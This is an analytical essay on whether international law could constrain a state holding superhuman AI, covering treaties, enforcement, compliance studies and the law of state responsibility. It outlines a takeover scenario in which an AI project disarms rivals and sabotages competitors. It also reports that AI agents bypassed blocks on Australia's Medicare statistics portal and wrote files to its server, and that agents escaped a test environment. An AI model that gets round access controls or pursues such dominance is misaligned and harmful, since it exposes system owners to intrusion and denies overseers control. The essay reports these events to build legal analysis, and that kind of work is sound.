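# Whether states with superhuman AI would be constrained by international law

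## The question and its background

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. Suppose one state has AI so far ahead of everyone else's that no rival or alliance of rivals could stop it by force. It wants the ice in the craters at the Moon's south pole and ownership of the ground around them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, bars states from appropriating any part of the Moon by claiming sovereignty, by occupying it or "by any other means". Other governments protest, but nothing they can do would hurt the state enough to deter it.

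The treaty might make no difference to what the state does. On one common view, states keep inconvenient rules only because others could punish them for a breach, and nobody could punish this state. But the state might also change its plan to fit the text, taking the ice without claiming the ground. The United States and its partners already read the treaty in a way that allows this. In the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon, they affirm that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation. The treaty would then have changed the state's behaviour, although maybe not in the way that other countries cared about. The stakes would be much higher if the dispute were over a neighbour's territory or other countries' freedom to build AI of their own.

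### How AI might produce such a lead

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including military, scientific and economic planning. A state has a decisive advantage when its lead in capability is so large that no other state or coalition could stop it from using force or pressure to get its way. A state can have superhuman AI without a decisive advantage, as might happen if three rival powers all had it.

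*AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sets a higher threshold. It uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead big enough for complete world domination. The lower threshold is enough for the question about law, because a state that can't rule the world can still ignore a treaty if no one is able to enforce it against that state.

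In Forethought's account, the route to such a lead begins with the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can). Assuming that the builders can make the system do what they intend, somebody has to decide what goals to give it. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would by default control both this system and the later ones the project builds. AI systems then take over the work of improving AI, and each generation speeds up the next. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and it brings the project to superhuman AI well before anyone else. Finally, the project uses this AI to gain power. Forethought suggests that it might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and keep competitors from building their own systems through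 sabotage, persuasion or force. It might also seize the resources of space and shut everyone else out of them, a scenario close to the lunar case. The project could hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but Forethought writes that this "would be the project's choice".

The question is more or less whether that last remark is right. If law constrains the project at all, the choice is not entirely free.

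Forethought calls its list of feats speculative, and published the note as work in progress on a line of research that its author did not plan to continue. It considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but claims only that nobody can rule out the extreme version, which would be very fast, very sustained and very concentrated in one project. That modest claim probably fits the evidence. The last step in the scenario seems the weakest, because armies need factories, mines and power stations as well as plans, and Forethought offers no timetable for building them. It also lists less dramatic futures, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope, and a worse one, in which AI with its own aims takes over and leaves little role for international law.

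Rivals could also threaten to go to war, or to withhold parts the leader needs to make chips, unless it gave them a copy of its model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. The second threat is credible because the chip industry spans many countries. Makers of the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A state could therefore have an overwhelming lead in cyberattack, for example, but still depend on imported machinery. Or its lead could be real but last only, say, eight months. In either case the state would still have to take other states into account, which weakens the case for expecting it to ignore international law.

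As of late 2026, the most capable AI models write and run code, act on their own across the internet and help design their successors, according to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a September opinion column in The Indian Express. In July, OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. These systems go far beyond chatbots but fall short of beating the best humans at nearly everything, and no state has yet gained a decisive advantage from them.

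### Where international law comes from

States make international law between themselves, because there is no world parliament. The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, contains the standard list of the law's sources: treaties, custom and general principles of law. It also lists court decisions and scholarly writing as aids to working out what the law is.

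Treaties bind the states that join them, but many allow a state to leave. The Outer Space Treaty allows withdrawal on one year's notice. A state that wanted to claim territory on the Moon could therefore give notice, wait a year and make its claim without breaching the treaty.

A state that left the treaty might still breach customary international law by claiming the Moon. A customary rule forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The rule binds every state, including those outside any treaty on the subject, except one that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Many international lawyers think the ban on claiming the Moon has become such a rule.

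Some rules, called peremptory norms, bind states even if they agree otherwise, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, so two governments cannot lawfully agree to divide a third country between them. The UN's International Law Commission wrote down a separate set of rules, in its 2001 Articles, on what follows when a state breaks an international obligation.

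None of this law mentions frontier AI, but a ban on invading a neighbour applies whatever technology the army uses. *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, an essay on the national security law website Just Security, argues that international law should be the starting point for governing AI because it gives states a tested common language. Its main example is human rights law, which it describes as a catalogue that all states have agreed on. This slightly overstates the agreement, since the United States has never ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights. Each of the two leading AI powers is therefore outside one of the two main human rights treaties, and on those subjects other states would have to rely on custom or on narrower agreements.

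### No police, and courts that need permission

Unlike a national legal system, international law has no police force, and its courts cannot hear a case against a state unless that state has consented.

A state can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in several ways. It can agree with its opponent to submit one particular dispute. It can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the court. Or it can declare in advance that it generally accepts the court's jurisdiction in disputes with other states that have made the same declaration, often with exceptions. Fewer than half of the UN's members have made such a declaration. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has one in force. The Outer Space Treaty contains no clause sending disputes to a court, so governments that objected to the lunar claim might be right about the law but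 have no court that could hear their case.

A state that has agreed in advance to be bound by a tribunal may still defy its ruling. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea commits its members to let outside judges decide many of their disputes, and the Philippines used it to bring a case against China. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague ruled unanimously against China's sweeping claims in the South China Sea. Browne (2026), in *China’s maritime playbook for AI*, recalls that China's foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper", and that China then stepped up its pressure on smaller neighbours. He takes the episode as an early sign of an order that rests on raw power, with lessons for the AI race. One case is not enough to establish that, but it is uncomfortable evidence, because China was able to defy the tribunal without anything close to a decisive advantage.

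The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Under the UN Charter, it can order sanctions or authorise military force when it finds a threat to international peace, and its orders bind every UN member. A state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice can also turn to the Council if its opponent ignores the judgment. But these decisions need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them by voting against, though not by abstaining.

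Under the UN Charter, a state must abstain when the Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which that state is a party. This rule does not cover votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. Other states cannot remove the veto without its consent, because any amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members.

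In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to weaponise AI, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. The two countries seem plainly to be the United States and China, which both hold a veto on the UN Security Council. The Council is the only body with a general legal power to coerce states, and because of the veto it could not lawfully order coercion against either of them. Abolishing the veto would not fix the problem, because nobody would be able to enforce the Council's resolutions against a state with a decisive advantage.

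### Why this matters for AI governance

Several plans for managing advanced AI depend on other countries trusting the leading state. Under benefit sharing, the leading state would pass on part of the wealth or technology that its AI produces. Under open global investment, foreigners would own shares in the companies that build the AI. Under other plans, a group of governments would build AGI together. In each case, the outsiders give up either their money or a rival programme early, and the leader delivers later, when it may be too strong for anyone to enforce the bargain.

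Such plans rely heavily on promises, as Forethought's note shows. Forethought argues that if the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, it is more desirable for a coalition of democratic countries to run it, with fixed and weighted votes for each member, though it does not claim that this is the best plan all things considered. The coalition should work under an interim agreement that binds its members to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, did in the 1960s. Countries outside the coalition should get major benefits and "credible reassurances" that nobody will violate their sovereignty later. Forethought worries that without these, they might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or launch military strikes.

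This is sensible, but Forethought never explains what would make the reassurances credible. By its own account, the project could end up able to do whatever it wanted. An outsider who believes that, and who also believes that law cannot constrain a state nobody can punish, should consider the promise nearly worthless and seriously consider sabotage. If law can constrain such a state even partly, the promise is worth something and waiting is less reckless. The answer therefore matters now, long before anyone has a decisive advantage.

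### What governments have said

On 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly met, the leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission issued a joint statement on the most advanced AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control, and its development and use to be "in line with international law". They call on companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators in, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also say UN members should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

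Norway and Finland started the initiative, and Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among those that joined. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and neither was India. The day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would not stifle the technology and would call it "super intelligence" from then on.

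The missing signatures don't change the legal obligations of the United States or China. The statement is not binding and creates no agency. Its sentence on international law adds no rule to the existing ones, which bind both countries whether or not they sign. The two governments withheld political support, above all for an institution that might one day monitor them. That still matters, because they are the states most likely to gain a decisive advantage.

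By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). On 9 November, France and five other countries signed the Paris Call, which builds on the September statement and commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the US companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the US or Chinese governments.

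Binding rules have been harder to agree on. In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces UN discussion of autonomous weapons back to 2013, and the effort to negotiate a treaty on them has recently suffered a setback. The Indian Express column points out that a UN expert group on cyber diplomacy first met in 2004 and produced eleven norms of responsible behaviour in 2015, but the norms are still voluntary and attacks on critical infrastructure continue. The United States and China agreed at their summit on 24 September to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. Lee (2026), a law professor, welcomes it in the column *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* as perhaps the minimum common ground available. A hotline helps the two governments avoid misunderstandings but does not limit what either may build.

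In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, published five days before the joint statement, Koh and Walton (2026) cite technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was once the State Department's top lawyer, so he has had to advise a powerful government on its obligations.

The most concrete idea for making such efforts enforceable is economic. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in the commentary that PYMNTS summarises, want middle powers to pool their markets and admit only AI companies that meet agreed safety requirements, and President Macron has argued for a similar condition based on the Paris Call. This could work well against a company or state that needs those customers, but a state whose AI had already automated most of its economy might not need them.

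## What it means for law to constrain a state

A legal rule constrains a state when the state acts differently from how it would have acted without the rule. Philosophers call this a counterfactual test. Nobody can observe what the state would have done otherwise, so any claim that law constrained a state depends partly on a guess.

Compliance is much easier to see than constraint. It means conduct that matches the rule, whatever the cause. Suppose a country has never wanted to invade its neighbour, because it has no claim to the land and a war would ruin its trade. It complies with the ban on aggression, but it still wouldn't invade if the ban disappeared. The law hasn't constrained the country, because its interests already coincide with the rule.

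Now suppose the country does want the land but doesn't invade because the neighbour has a powerful ally. If the ally would fight anyway, to stop a rival from growing, the ban adds nothing. If the ally would fight only because the invasion was illegal, the ban does restrain the country, but only through the threat of the ally's army. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore that threat. So when law seems to have restrained a state in the past, it matters a great deal whether it did so through the threat of force by other states.

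Law can also constrain a state that breaks it. A government that promises to halve its pollution but cuts it by only a quarter has broken its promise, but the promise still made a difference if the government would otherwise have cut nothing. So compliance rates can understate the influence of law as well as overstate it.

### The Cuban quarantine

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers discussed air strikes and an invasion. Kennedy instead ordered the navy to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island, and called this a "quarantine". Abram Chayes, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, took part in the deliberations and in 1974 published a book on the role of law in the crisis.

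Chayes explained in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that a blockade uses naval force against neutral as well as Soviet ships, and that the UN Charter forbids force without a justification. The Department of Justice (1961) had advised the year before the crisis that international law ordinarily allows a blockade only in a state of war. Self-defence was the obvious argument, but the Charter allows it "if an armed attack occurs", and nobody had attacked. Claiming self-defence would also have raised questions about American missiles in Europe, according to the summary of a Chayes interview in the online archive Digital Commonwealth. The lawyers therefore recommended asking the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body, to authorise the blockade. Kennedy announced the quarantine on 22 October, the OAS approved it on the 23rd, and it took effect on the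 24th.

Just Security's *International Law Was Key to Solving the Cold War's Greatest Crisis* draws on Chayes's book, but the counterfactual test supports a weaker claim than the one in its title. Kennedy had good nonlegal reasons to avoid an air strike. His generals could not promise to destroy every missile, and killing Soviet soldiers might have started a nuclear war. He might well have preferred a blockade even without the UN Charter. Law more plausibly shaped the details, such as the request to the OAS and the choice of a word other than "blockade". Even there, Kennedy announced his decision before the OAS had voted, which suggests he was not waiting for its permission.

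The quarantine's legality is also doubtful. Quincy Wright, a leading international lawyer of the time, thought it clearly illegal, as Opinio Juris' *Remembering Abe Chayes on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) recalls. The Charter requires the Security Council to authorise enforcement action by regional bodies, and a Soviet veto ruled that out. The American lawyers answered that the quarantine did not count as enforcement because the OAS had only recommended it. Brunson MacChesney, in a comment printed alongside *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense* in 1963, defended the measures as moderate and designed to prevent war. He added that states will react to threats to their survival in any case, and that condemning such reactions would only push them outside the law.

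The obvious problem with that argument is that if lawyers stretch a rule to cover whatever a frightened state was going to do, the rule no longer changes what the state does. Aron put the position more bluntly in *Raymond Aron's "International Law"*, saying that a "realistic" international law might let small countries choose their own form of government but could not let them acquire missile bases.

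Chayes had also advised on the decisions he described, so he had some stake in finding that the advice mattered. His most believable evidence is probably that the lawyers chose not to claim self-defence, even though the argument was convenient. But they made that choice partly because the Soviet Union could have used the same argument against American missiles. A state with no serious rival would have less to fear from the precedent.

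### Four grades of constraint

A yes or no answer hides most of what happened in 1962. Law can affect an act in four ways, which run from strong to weak:

- It stops the act.
- It raises the price, so that the state needs a stronger reason to go ahead.
- It changes how the state acts, as when a state takes ice from the Moon without claiming the ground.
- It changes only how the state justifies the act, as when lawyers write an opinion for a decision that their leaders have already made.

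The quarantine fits the last two descriptions fairly well. Law may also have made an air strike less attractive, but there is no good evidence that it prevented one.

How much each grade of constraint matters depends on the act. Suppose a state with a decisive advantage plans to disarm its rivals and keep them from ever building comparable AI. The rivals are safe if law stops the plan, but if law only adds drawbacks, they are safe only when the drawbacks are more than the leaders will accept. Leaders who expect permanent control would accept a lot. The added drawbacks might still lead a divided government to reject the plan, or delay it until the state's lead had shrunk.

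Changing how the state carries out the plan would not protect the rivals' independence, but it might determine whether millions of people die, whether the rivals keep their own courts and elections, and whether anyone can later undo the arrangement. If the state accepted a real expiry date on its control, it would no longer be seizing lasting dominance. Changing only the justification would do almost nothing to help the rivals at the time, though their lawyers might use it later.

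Making violations less attractive is often enough for ordinary rules, such as those on tariffs or fishing, because a state faces the same choice year after year and an occasional breach does limited harm. The seizure of lasting dominance is an unusually hard test for law because it takes only one breach.

### Obeying rules that ask for little

The best-known optimistic claim about international law comes from the American law professor Louis Henkin, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that almost all nations probably observe almost all of international law almost all of the time. Henkin was giving his judgment rather than counting cases, but later researchers largely agreed with him about treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, for example, argued that most breaches come from unclear wording, weak administration or events that a government can't control, and that talking and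 technical help work better than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding that states usually comply with treaties but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and at fifteen in a district that has not. The totals are about the same, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras with less time to practise may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly tend to choose treaties they can keep, and rarely spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that most treaties ask for only modest departures from what states would have done anyway.

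They call the size of that departure the depth of cooperation. In their main example, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by cheating. Only the threat that the other side will return to high tariffs for some time holds the agreement together. To support a 5 percent cut, the punishment has to last two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

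The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but without any threat of punishment, the same model supports no cut at all. Other countries would have almost no such threat against a state with a decisive advantage. The model includes only the payoffs from trade as a motive for keeping a promise, so it can't show that no other motive exists. But it does show why Henkin's observation is weak evidence here, since we can learn little about whether states would keep a hard promise from their near-perfect record on easy ones.

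### The IMF test

Political scientists could measure constraint directly by studying Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports. IMF members choose when to accept, and the IMF does not punish them for holding back or directly reward them for accepting. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, argued in 2000 that accepting still binds a government, because investors will trust it less if it then breaks its word. After controlling for the economic conditions she could measure, she found that countries that had accepted were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

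von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The raw difference is large. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in about 26 percent of the years on record, against 76 percent for those that had not. But countries began to change well before they signed. Starting about four years ahead, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had already lifted their restrictions, so the treaty may mostly have picked out governments that had decided to open up. In von Stein's terms, it screened them and did not constrain them.

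Nobody can directly measure a government's commitment to open markets, so von Stein estimated three equations together: one for which countries sign, one for restrictions among signatories and one for restrictions among the rest. She allowed the unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restrictions, and found that the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. She then predicted how the average non-signatory would behave with and without signing. Signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, but the effect almost disappeared after that.

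Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that sincerely wants open payments may still be tempted to restrict them in a crisis, and having signed may make it try harder to resist. They also found a serious flaw in von Stein's method. One of her variables marked the years after a country had signed, so it predicted almost perfectly whether the country had signed, and the estimates would not settle on the right answer however much data she had. When Simmons and Hopkins changed one assumption at a time, correcting for hidden motives reduced the first-year effect only from about 14 points to 10. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each handled the passage of time.

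Simmons and Hopkins then compared each new signatory with a similar country that had not signed. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points. Matching also doesn't account for motives that nobody has measured.

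Simmons and Hopkins have the stronger statistical argument, and the commitment probably did have some effect of its own. But it restrains states by leading investors to penalize violations, and a state that no longer needed investors could ignore that penalty.

### What 224 studies found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that had tried to measure the effects of treaties, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security mostly had no measurable effect.

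The IMF case fits the exception because Article VIII is a rule about finance, but that also makes the case a poor guide to a seizure of power, which belongs under security. Two members of the team, Poirier and Hoffman, qualify the broader result in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, where they acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance may simply lack enough rigorous studies. The synthesis also measured whether treaties achieved their goals, not whether they changed what governments did. A treaty against child labour might lead a government to pass and enforce new laws while poverty kept children at work.

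On treaty design, the team's main finding was that enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty body, helped. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This seems to support Downs and his co-authors, but outside trade and finance the finding appears to rest on only two treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that enforcement clauses appeared in two of the five environmental treaties and in none of the 28 on human rights, security and the other remaining subjects. Poirier adds in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without such clauses, perhaps because trading partners and markets enforce them.

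The timing also makes it hard to credit the binding rule itself with much of the effect. The studies found the largest effects when governments signed. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the effects were much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty entered into force, which is normally when it starts to bind. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. Von Stein's findings suggest another possibility, that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

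### Whether it is law at all

An older objection would make this measurement unnecessary. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English legal philosopher, held that a law is a command from a sovereign who can punish disobedience. No sovereign stands above states, so Austin classed international law as a kind of morality, supported by general opinion rather than imposed by a ruler.

H. L. A. Hart gave the standard reply in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A gunman can force someone to hand over money, but he doesn't create a duty to pay, so threats can't be what makes a rule binding. Much ordinary law, such as the rules that let people make wills and contracts, isn't a command. For Hart, a legal rule exists where people use it as a standard to guide their own conduct and to criticise others. States do this with international law all the time, as they did in the argument over the quarantine. Hart thought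 international law was less developed than a national system, but he counted it as law.

Hart seems right about this, and most international lawyers now agree with him. But a state can accept that a rule is law, cite it against others and still break it when enough is at stake. Showing that a rule is legally binding therefore doesn't show that a state will follow it.

Hart also explained why states might manage without organised sanctions when individuals can't. One reason he gave was that starting a war is very risky even for the strongest state, because the outcome is hard to predict. But a state with a decisive advantage could predict the outcome quite well.

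## When a state has committed an international wrong

A government accused of breaking international law can answer that somebody else did the act, that no rule forbade it, or that special circumstances justified it. The law of state responsibility provides the general rules for judging such answers, and it applies to every state, however strong.

The law of state responsibility consists of secondary rules, which determine when a state has broken a primary rule and what it then owes. Primary rules set out what states must or must not do, such as the ban on invading a neighbour or the duty to protect foreign embassies. National law has a similar split between a particular contract and the general law on breach of contract. A new technology therefore doesn't need its own law of responsibility, provided that some primary rule covers what people do with it.

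### The ILC Articles

The standard text is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted them in August 2001 after nearly 45 years of work and more than thirty reports. Progress came largely from Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer who took over the project in the 1960s. He set aside the primary rules, which define states' obligations, because governments disagreed on them too much, and concentrated on the general rules that apply when a state breaches an obligation. The ILC later dropped a draft article on "state crimes" such as aggression, so the final text covers responsibility and repair but not punishment.

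The Articles are not a treaty. In December 2001 the General Assembly commended them to governments and left open what to do with them next. Its Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions, has discussed them every three years since. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* records that in 2025 the Committee took them up at four meetings in October and November, and set up a working group on whether to turn them into a convention. In the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025), a State Department lawyer said that the Articles had given states useful guidance but that views on the next step still differed. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) ranks them among the ILC's most important achievements. In earlier sessions both governments had argued that negotiating a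 treaty might unravel the text. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations, but there is still no convention.

The Articles on State Responsibility are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as a statement of customary law. The UN Secretary-General's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025) compiles decisions on the subject by international courts and tribunals. Customary status is an advantage when the state is very powerful, because the state cannot withdraw from the law of responsibility as it could from the Outer Space Treaty.

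Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The state need not have meant any harm or caused any damage, unless the primary rule makes intent or damage part of the wrong.

### Whose act was the Medicare intrusion?

In June 2026 OpenAI had its AI agents research public health spending on the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal repeatedly blocked them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that on 18 June the agents tried other routes, got into non-public parts of the portal and wrote files to its internal server (Common Dreams, *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal*, 2026). They don't appear to have reached anyone's medical data. *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Live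 Science) explains that the portal holds only aggregate figures and is separate from the systems for individual claims. OpenAI reported the incident to the Australian government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox.

The settled rules on attribution were written for people, and international courts have no established practice on AI agents. Applying those rules to the portal and the invented variations below therefore takes some judgment.

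OpenAI is a private company, and the agents were taking part in an internal test, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. A company's conduct is not attributable to a state just because the company is headquartered there. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* finds no sign that either Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion. On the facts as they appear, the intrusion into the portal is not attributable to the United States. That would be true even if the US government bought other services from OpenAI, because attribution depends on the particular conduct. OpenAI might still be liable under Australian law, and Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls for a prosecution, but that would be a case against the company.

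Under Article 11, private conduct can later become the state's if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. In 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, apparently without orders. Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and in 1980 the ICJ held that this had turned the militants' acts into acts of Iran. If US officials had accepted the files taken from the Medicare portal, defended the intrusion and told OpenAI to continue, Australia could make a similar argument, though a few approving remarks probably wouldn't be enough.

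Suppose a foreign government had hired a company to obtain the unpublished figures, and the company had used an AI agent to break in. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The government asked for the intrusion, so the intrusion is the government's act even though a contractor carried it out.

Attributing the break-in to the government is much harder if the government asked only for published statistics and the contractor's agent broke in to get more. Under the ILC's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally take on the risk that the outsiders will act unlawfully in carrying them out. A court would ask whether the break-in was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. An order to get the data by any available means would count heavily against the government.

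Australia could also try to prove control. The ICJ set the standard in 1986, when Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contras, a rebel force. The court found that financing, training and equipping the contras, and even choosing their targets, did not make the United States responsible for all their abuses. It would have needed "effective control" of the specific operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 a UN criminal tribunal proposed a looser test of overall control, but the ICJ declined to use it for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide. A government that paid for the contractor's AI agent and received its results would therefore probably not be responsible for an unexpected intrusion, but it could be if its officials steered the agent during the operation.

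The rules are stricter for the state's own institutions. Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of all its organs, from ministers to junior soldiers. Article 5 adds bodies that the law has given some public power, such as a private company that runs a prison. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible when these organs or bodies exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. In the Caire case of 1929, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who had killed a French citizen after he refused to give them money. Although they were plainly not following orders, they had used their position and the means that came with it.

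Suppose a foreign health ministry runs the agent itself, and the agent breaks into the portal even though staff told it to use only public sources. The break-in would probably still be attributed to the state. Article 7 was written for people who disobey instructions, and no person did so here, but officials chose the agent, gave it a task and connected it to the internet as part of their jobs. It would be odd if a state had to answer for a soldier who ignored orders but not for a program its ministry couldn't control.

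### Whether there was a breach

Even a deliberate break-in by the foreign ministry would be wrongful only if it breached a primary rule, and showing such a breach might well be the weakest part of Australia's case.

Copying statistics and adding files to a server is not a use of force. It also doesn't fit easily under the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ limited that ban to coercion over matters that a state has a right to decide for itself, and the agents didn't force Australia to do anything. International law has no general ban on spying either.

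Australia would probably have to rely on its sovereignty, and governments disagree about what sovereignty forbids online. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, treats respect for sovereignty as a rule that some intrusions break. France takes a broad view of the rule. The British government said in 2018 that it did not think a separate rule of this kind existed for cyber operations. The files written to the server help Australia's case a little because they altered the system, but the damage seems to have been slight.

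Two states could remove much of this doubt by agreeing to a specific rule. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests treaties that restrict AI agents from entering designated national data networks. Under such a rule, Australia would no longer need to win an argument about what sovereignty means.

### Excuses, and how narrow necessity is

A state may admit that it did something that would normally break international law, but argue that the circumstances made it lawful. The ILC calls these "circumstances precluding wrongfulness". The examples below assume that the foreign ministry broke into the Medicare portal and that this would otherwise have breached international law.

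| Excuse | What the state must show | When it might apply to the portal |
|---|---|---|
| Consent (Article 20) | The affected state validly agreed to the act | Australia had asked the ministry to test the portal's security |
| Self-defence (Article 21) | The act was lawful self-defence under the UN Charter | Hardly ever, since the portal posed no threat of attack |
| Countermeasures (Article 22) | The act answered an earlier wrong by the other state, within set limits | Australia had unlawfully entered the ministry's systems and refused to stop |
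| Force majeure (Article 23) | An irresistible force or unforeseen event made it materially impossible to obey the rule | A third state had seized control of the agent in a way nobody could have prevented |
| Distress (Article 24) | An official had no other reasonable way to save her own life or the lives of people in her care | The portal held information that an official needed in a medical emergency |
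| Necessity (Article 25) | The act was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril | Hardly ever, given how little the portal contains |

Force majeure would be the ministry's most tempting excuse, because it could say that the agent had malfunctioned. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, writes that a simple mechanical failure in a weapon usually counts as force majeure, but that a state may still be responsible for a design flaw it overlooked. If an agent looks for another way into a website that has blocked it, that seems closer to a design flaw. The excuse also fails if the state accepted the risk. According to Live Science, OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents have affected dozens of outside parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems. A ministry that deployed a similar agent today without safeguards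 could hardly call an intrusion unforeseen.

Necessity is the excuse a state in an AI race would be most likely to use. Under the ILC's Article 25, a state may not plead necessity unless its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The state must also not have seriously impaired an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, the plea fails if the state contributed to the danger or if the obligation it broke rules out necessity as an excuse.

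Hungary tried this argument after it abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, saying that the dams threatened its environment and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that a country's natural environment could be an essential interest. But it found that the dangers were uncertain and not imminent, that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and that Hungary had helped create the situation. The court added that a distant danger might still be imminent if it was already certain and inevitable.

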